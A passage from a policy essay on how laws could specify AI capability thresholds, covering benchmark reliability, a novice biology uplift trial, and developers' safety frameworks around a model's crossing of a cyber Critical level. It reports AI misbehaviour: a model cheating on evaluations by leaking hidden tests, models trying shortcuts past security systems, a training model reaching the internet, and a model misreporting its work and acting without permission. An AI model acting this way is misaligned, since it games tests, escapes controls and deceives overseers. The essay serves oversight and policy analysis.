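Which row is best depends on how much harm each error does. If approving an unsafe system does a thousand times as much harm as approving a safe one does good, as in the calculation that opened the discussion of exceptions, no more than about one approved system in a thousand should be unsafe. None of these pass marks achieves that, and a regulator using this test would have to refuse about 48 of the 90 safe systems to achieve it. If failing the test only triggers more paperwork, even the very strict mark might be acceptable.

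A more accurate test reduces both errors. If it were right 99% of the time for both safe and unsafe systems, it would approve only one unsafe system in every ten such groups of applicants and refuse about one safe system in each group. Improving the test may therefore help both sides far more than arguing about the pass mark.

The regulator also has to know how accurate its test is, and the 3 ÷ *n* rule applies here too. To show with 95% confidence that the test misses fewer than 1% of unsafe systems, the regulator would have to try it on about 300 systems known to be unsafe and catch every one. If it caught all of only ten such systems, it could conclude with the same confidence only that the test misses fewer than 26%. Researchers can build deliberately flawed models to enlarge the sample, but a test that catches planted flaws may still miss flaws that arise by accident.

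## Experiments on measuring capabilities

The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that a tester can tell whether a model succeeded and that a second tester would record the same result. Tests of frontier models in 2025 and 2026 often met neither condition. Several models received very different scores for the same ability, usually because of a choice that a specification would have to settle in advance.

### How often the model must succeed

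METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, expresses their ability at software work as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR times people on more than a hundred tasks and runs the model about eight times on each. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

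On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A one-hour ceiling would therefore have prohibited the model if it applied to the 50% horizon, but permitted it if it applied to the 80% horizon. If the success curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, the odds of success on a task of *t* minutes are about (289/*t*)^0.585. This formula gives a 20% horizon of about 52 hours, though METR had too few long tasks to confirm it.

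Which of these figures a law should use depends on how much a failure harms the user. A hospital that uses a model needs it to succeed nearly every time. For a criminal who can discard four failed attempts to get one that works, the relevant figure is closer to the 20% horizon. A rule against misuse should therefore use a low success rate as its threshold, or count a task as completed if any of, say, ten attempts succeeds.

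The estimate was also imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*). METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the change raised Opus 4.5's horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%, but lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. A five-hour ceiling would have allowed Opus 4.5 before the revision and prohibited it afterwards, although the model was the same. A specification has to name the edition of the test and state whether findings under an old edition remain valid.

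### What counts as a success

In June 2026, METR obtained three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from a single evaluation because the model cheated so often. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

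METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but this left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the interval widened to between 13 and 11,400 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so METR would have had little evidence about tasks of that length even without the cheating. A legal ceiling at 16 hours would rest on those five tasks, however many times the model attempted each.

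The right way to score cheating depends on the property in the rule. A stolen answer provides little evidence about whether a model can write software. But if the rule concerns breaking into computers, finding the hidden tests demonstrates some of that skill, and scoring it as a failure would understate the danger. Drafters should define cheating separately for each property and appoint someone to read the records of each attempt.

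A regulatory trigger should also specify what happens when a model cheats on so many test attempts that its capability can't be measured reliably. The trigger's duties could apply until a better test exists. The developer should not be exempt from them in the meantime, because it would then benefit from a model that ruins its own test.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. A confidentiality agreement also let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A statutory tester would need the right to publish its verdict without the developer's approval.

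### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models.

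Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, and the higher score cost about $7,000 less. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had noticed a similar effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels with the two settings enabled.

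Comparisons that ignore the harness can mislead. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a large improvement but much smaller than the headlines implied.

A more elaborate harness does not always raise a model's score, so a regulator could not simply multiply every score by three. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's harnesses with Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialised coding products. Neither product gave the models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, a longer time horizon than METR's harnesses did.

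A common harness is the fairest way to compare companies, but a limit on danger should be based on the highest score that any available harness can produce, because a determined user will look for that harness too. A specification could apply its pass mark to the best result and require the developer to give testers every setting that it uses itself. It would also need to set a generous token limit. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI increased the number of tokens allowed per problem tenfold in its FrontierMath test after models increasingly ran out.

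### Tests with faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. The model receives a bug description and the surrounding code, and succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests based on the original human fix. Three experts checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

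The review found serious faults in 82 of the problems it examined (59.4%). In one case, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. If no model could honestly pass those 82 problems, the highest honest score on the whole set would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models' training data also included the answers. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them referred from memory to release notes that named an option missing from the problem description.

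OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and the Center for AI Safety adopted it for its public dashboard, as announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a panel of engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

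Overly strict tests can lower a score by rejecting correct work, and weak tests can raise it by accepting incomplete work. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were sound, but the leading model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587, so at least 105 of those must have been broken. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' revision histories, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

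Mathematical tests can contain errors too, even though an answer is either right or wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI. An AI-assisted review helped find errors in 42% of the 350 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of them and removed the other 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

A law that relies on a test score should therefore require an independent audit of the questions before the test takes effect, set a maximum fault rate, and specify whether a correction reopens past decisions. The questions should also be kept secret from every developer, so that there is no doubt about whether a company seeking permission to train a model benefited from seeing them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 private problems in the benchmark's hardest section, Tier 4. In this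 case there is no sign that access helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### How long a test stays useful

In July 2025, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was 6.3%, or three of 48 problems, and most leading models solved none (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Later records included 13% for GPT-5 Pro and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. If scores keep rising, a test becomes saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks for the test to distinguish between them. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter left almost no room for a better model to score higher.

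A legal trigger meant to single out the most advanced models, as the EU's definition does, would stop working once the test was saturated, with every leading model scoring near 100%. A ceiling of 50% on the same test would still work, because a model that scores 98% has crossed it. Leaked answers would undermine both the trigger and the ceiling, since even a weak model could then get a high score.

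AI systems take longer to master a much harder test, but its early scores reveal little about their abilities. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved conjectures and asked AI systems to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Because the problems are unsolved, there is no answer key that could leak or need correcting. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra resolved two conjectures (3%). Another system could become much better at mathematics and still score zero. The choice of problems was also "highly subjective", according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, because Bloom picked his favourites among those he considered important and difficult.

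A specification could state in advance when to retire a test, for example once the best model passes 80%. The regulator would then run the old and new tests on the same group of models and set the new pass mark so that the same models pass and fail. It would have to do this before scores on the old test saturate and no longer distinguish the models.

### Combined indices

An index that combines many tests could remain useful longer than any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses results from all its tests to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models that have taken different tests. The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires roughly this kind of comparison. A developer would also find it harder to manipulate twenty tests than one.

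How models rank depends on which abilities an index measures. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra leads the overall index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A legal threshold of 165 would cover only Astra if the law used the overall index, and only Fable 5.1 if it used the software engineering index.

Indices also have the problems of the tests they combine. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 57 on a rival index at its highest effort setting and 43 at its lowest. Artificial Analysis has also published a score of 53 for the highest setting. If a legislature adopted such an index without fixing one edition in law, a private organisation could move the legal threshold by revising its methods.

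Averaging is a more serious defect when an index is used to grant an exception. Suppose an index averages ten tests, one of which covers virology. A model that scores 90 on virology and 10 on each of the other tests averages 18, while a harmless office assistant might average 50. An index is a reasonable way to decide which models to study more closely, but a permission should depend on a test of the specific danger that worries the legislature.

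### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the most thorough public attempt at such a test. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus that carried a fluorescent protein. They received safety training but no protocols, and had up to 39 four-hour sessions.

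Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

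Other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

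The trial was too small to settle whether AI helped, because the work proved harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The results also cast doubt on written tests as a substitute for laboratory work. The models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet they often gave novices wrong DNA sequences. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A rule based on written scores would probably have overstated how much these models helped beginners in 2025. Experienced biologists, who can recognise a bad answer, might have gained more.

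### One result, two verdicts

A law might prohibit models that give novices "meaningful uplift". Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on what counts as meaningful, so the drafters would have to choose a number. The table applies three possible limits to the pooled estimate and its interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

| Uplift the law forbids | If the government must prove a breach | If the developer must prove compliance |
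|---|---|---|
| Any increase in success | Allowed, because the interval includes no effect | Refused, because the interval includes an increase |
| A doubling or more | Allowed, because the interval includes smaller effects | Refused, because the interval extends past 2 |
| A tripling or more | Allowed | Allowed, because the whole interval lies below 3 |

If a limit falls inside the interval, the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. On this evidence, a government that had to prove a breach before restricting a model would fail, and so would a developer that had to prove compliance to get an exception. A larger trial would narrow the interval but would be expensive. If about 6.6% of novices succeed without AI and AI has no effect, a trial of the three core tasks needs around 365 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. If AI multiplies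 the success rate by 1.4, the trial needs nearly 1,200 in each group.

The choice of formula for the confidence interval can determine whether a model passes. The invented specification for pathogens required the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval to lie below 5 percentage points. For the three core tasks, the standard textbook formula puts the upper end at 4.9 points, so the models would pass. Newcombe's method, which works better with small numbers of successes, puts it at 5.4 points, so they would fail. The drafters should name the formula before the trial begins so that neither side can choose one to suit the result it wants.

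### Why a test gives a lower bound

A test result is a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that genuinely completes a task can do it, while one that fails may only have lacked the right prompt, tool or budget. For example, changing two settings tripled Sol's early scores on ARC-AGI-3. In the biology trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to the models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, or perform below their full ability.

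The bound holds only for genuine successes. Leaked answers, cheating and weak tests can raise a recorded score above the model's real ability, so somebody has to check the successes as well as the failures.

A lower bound on a model's ability works as a regulatory trigger because the regulator can act on whatever ability anyone has demonstrated. If a university finds a better harness six months after the official test and the model's score crosses the threshold, the duties begin then, so the official test has delayed them but not prevented them.

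To grant an exception, the regulator needs to know the most that the model could do for any user, and failed attempts cannot establish this, however many there are. A safety margin would help. Suppose the law excludes models that can complete hour-long hacking tasks half the time, and better elicitation after release has at most quadrupled the length of the tasks that earlier models could complete at that rate. The regulator could then set the limit at 15 minutes. This would exclude every model that scores between 15 minutes and an hour, including many that would never have improved enough to be dangerous. It could also still admit a model that later passes an hour, because a future harness might increase the task length eightfold.

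Testers can also work harder than a typical attacker, for example by fine-tuning the model on the prohibited task. The regulator could pay a bounty to anyone who gets the model to perform better than it did in the official test, and suspend the exception when someone succeeds. These measures bring the lower bound on the model's capability closer to the true value, but the size of the remaining gap is still unknown.

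The remaining doubt is greatest for general-purpose models and smaller for narrow systems such as the protein-design model, whose limited outputs rule out many abilities regardless of the prompt.

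## How developers' own thresholds have worked in practice

Developers of general-purpose models must decide what to train and release despite that doubt, and the largest have published rules for doing so. A frontier safety framework names dangerous capabilities in advance and describes the safeguards a company will need when a model reaches them. These thresholds are the closest thing to capability specifications that anyone has applied to real frontier models. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra crossed one of the highest, so we can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did.

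### How the frameworks tie capabilities to safeguards

OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capabilities as those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities as those that could open unprecedented ones. A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

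In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it needed stronger protection against theft and misuse. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a level for the same weapons, which a model reaches if it helps people with low or moderate resources in a way that leads to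 "additional expected harm at severe scale".

All three sentences describe a property, but none includes a pass mark, a confidence level or an independent tester. "Significantly" and "severe" leave as much room for dispute as "meaningfully" did in the pathogen example. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies it compared call for tests that draw out a model's full capabilities, and for a halt if the developer's safeguards are inadequate, but the developer decides whether they are adequate.

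Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes similar arrangements at Anthropic, which refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and at Google DeepMind, which refers them to internal councils. None of these bodies is a regulator or an outside auditor.

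Developers can also change their own thresholds. AiNews quotes a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A legal threshold with such a clause would weaken for every company as soon as one ignored it.

### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

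A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would score 54%. It would score 75% on governance, because companies can borrow methods such as internal audits from other industries, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to their competitors.

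OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard", but it didn't define that standard. The company could therefore satisfy the condition for resuming development by writing the standard itself.

The scores have limits as evidence. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and used a benchmark that SaferAI researchers had helped to propose. They assessed what companies wrote, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. A better test of a framework is how the company behaves when one of its models reaches a threshold.

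### Astra crosses the Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening its security when the first worrying test results for Astra arrived a few weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reasons or evidence it published |
|---|---|---|
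| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Preliminary tests and expert assessments, without scores |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold | The Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements |
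| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Hacking results, refusal rates and tests of the model's behaviour |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | Further details promised in a system card, the report that accompanies a model |

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), was usefully cautious. The company said it had reached its conclusion only the night before. It acted because it could not rule out that Astra had a capability, without waiting for proof that it did. This put the burden of proof on showing that the capability was absent, as an exception to a pause would.

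The training pause had more than one cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and Astra, and says the company needs to go beyond its existing framework. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath in an interview quoted by thezvi that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Misalignment concerns a model's propensities, which the capability levels do not measure.

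By 1 September the evidence about Astra's abilities was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In other tests it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

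One browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems. OpenAI applied the designation anyway, against its own commercial interest, and so had to meet a higher standard. Another company, or OpenAI under more commercial pressure, could use the word "many" to reach the opposite conclusion from the same results.

### Who decided that Astra was safe to release

There was less evidence about safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker makes ten attempts and each independently has an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. The figure for the whole system should be lower because OpenAI also has filters that may catch what the model lets through. An outsider would need the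 combined failure rate of the model and filters to know how much lower.

OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left shortcuts that would require attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried the shortcuts in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, no attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a rate of 3%, even if Astra behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

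OpenAI itself decided that this was enough. Under its framework, the advisory group makes a recommendation and management decides. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, says the board's safety committee can in effect block a release, but has doubts about how that power works in practice. OpenAI mentioned external attempts to break Astra's safeguards but published no outside assessment of whether the safeguards met the Critical standard. It said the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but a critic who considers a 91.5% refusal rate too low has no published pass mark to compare it with.

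It is hard to tell whether OpenAI obeyed its own halt clause. The company never stopped all work on Astra. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and it restarted the large run four days before announcing that the model was Critical. OpenAI could argue that the clause applied only once it had concluded that the model was Critical, and that it had specified suitable safeguards by then. A critic could reply that a company unable to rule out the Critical level should already have halted. Both readings are reasonable, and the framework does not define the standard that would decide between them.

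The case does show that a threshold can influence a company. OpenAI tested for a capability it had described in advance, announced an unwelcome result and delayed valuable work. The monitoring it now requires uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. But 27 days passed between "cannot rule out" and release, and in that time the company set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result.

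### Pauses without a capability threshold

OpenAI's next two interruptions were unrelated to a capability level. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a gap in the company's network restrictions. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A week after the incident, the company cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

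thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the reasons. The new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A rule that measured only capability would have let GPT-6.1 Astra through if it was no more capable than the model already on sale.

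In that case, the safer decision also served OpenAI's commercial interests. Customers dislike an assistant that lies about its work, and OpenAI already had a better-behaved product to sell. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do with a model that pleased its customers but endangered other people.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that a company's promises don't fully predict its conduct. Its revised policy of February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and no longer commits it to pause when it lacks a significant lead over competitors. The new condition would release Anthropic from pausing when the race is closest, which is when every company has most reason to cut corners, although a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of new advanced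 models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

These few cases show that a frontier developer can interrupt a large training run, withhold a finished model and survive commercially, but they can't establish how reliably companies respond to their own thresholds. Even if we generously count all three responses as proper, the true rate could still be as low as 37%, because a company that responds properly 37% of the time has a 5% chance of doing so three times in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but two of them followed public embarrassment over the Hugging Face break-in.

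The public also learns mainly about cases that companies choose to announce. A developer that explained away a worrying result would have little reason to publish it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left, says that the company is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it moves from one launch to the next (Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). This is one person's judgement, but he could see decisions that outsiders could not.

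### Company frameworks under California law

Under California's SB 53, a court might enforce these voluntary documents. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The rule gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A developer that writes "we will halt if the model solves 15 of these 20 tasks" risks a fine if it doesn't halt, but it is almost impossible to prove that a developer violated "we may consider additional measures."

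Companies can also separate the promises they make to regulators from their other promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document for California and the EU, and described its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current law (OpenAI, 2026). The compliance document covers released models, but covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. Most of the Astra sequence happened before release. A statute meant to control training would have to specify which promises are binding and apply them from the start of a training run.

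In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the law for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, a year after it passed. They see it as a way of gathering evidence, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it, and public bodies check their claims. They consider the law a critical first step, but say California still needs stronger evaluation organisations, fuller reports of serious incidents and a response to AI systems that automate AI research.

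The review is mainly a guide for officials, and it supports the law's general approach more than it tests whether companies have complied. It discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency services office, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves illustrate how small the pool of experts is, and a state that wants independent testers will have to compete with the companies for them.

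In November, California also sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case reaches trial, it could produce internal records far more informative than the company's announcements.

### Outside assessors

Independent auditors could reduce reliance on self-reporting. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. They recommend the first for frontier developers generally and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. At the second level, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. They would review internal use of models, computing records and how the company makes safety decisions, and they would interview staff. An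 auditor at this level could have asked who approved Astra's release and what the advisory group recommended.

Anthropic pledged in September to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In a pilot inside OpenAI over the summer, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had already found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring, though they had not verified its fixes and had agreed to publish only a summary (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

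On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models might secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

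These are serious investigations by credible groups, but none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job. The assessors also have much less freedom than employees. They cannot see the company's internal messages, and OpenAI must be informed before they have a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

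The publication rules are better than those of the summer pilot. Apollo can publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the arrangement still makes it easy for the company to hide things. An employee who knows of a breach would have to raise it through a process the company controls.

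OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, both of which Brundage and colleagues recommend. The programme also gives assessors deeper access to models and training records than most earlier evaluations did. It falls short of the second assurance level mainly because each assessor examines a narrow question that the company has agreed to, and nobody examines the whole.

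Outside scrutiny of Anthropic has focused on AI that speeds up AI research. Boise State Public Radio reports that a recent account of how much the company uses AI to develop new models has prompted concern among researchers and calls for regulation. There is still little public evidence of what evaluators with employee-level access can discover at Anthropic, so its pledge is no better a basis for a legal rule than OpenAI's pilots.

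### Safety cases before training continues

In September, OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat safety cases as support for a decision to deploy a system, whereas OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, to training.

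A safety case can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. A developer can no longer make the first argument about cybersecurity for a model like Astra, so it has to rely on the other two. The developer can use capability tests to learn that it needs these arguments, but the tests provide little of the evidence for them.

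The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed guidelines. The developer would show that its training does not reward cheating, that the model cannot escape its test environment, and that monitors would catch misbehaviour. It would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further progress if the rate exceeded a set value. It would also keep records of the model's actions in storage that nobody can alter. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or public use of the finished model.

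Several senior managers would judge the case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. These managers would read the same document and work for the same employer, so they would probably make the same mistakes, and several vetoes therefore offer less protection than they seem to. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to prevent incidents and perhaps to play down any that occur.

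By November the process was in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Its advisory group may review these decisions, and the board committee oversees them. Transluce, an outside organization, will see some of the safety case documents but cannot stop a run.

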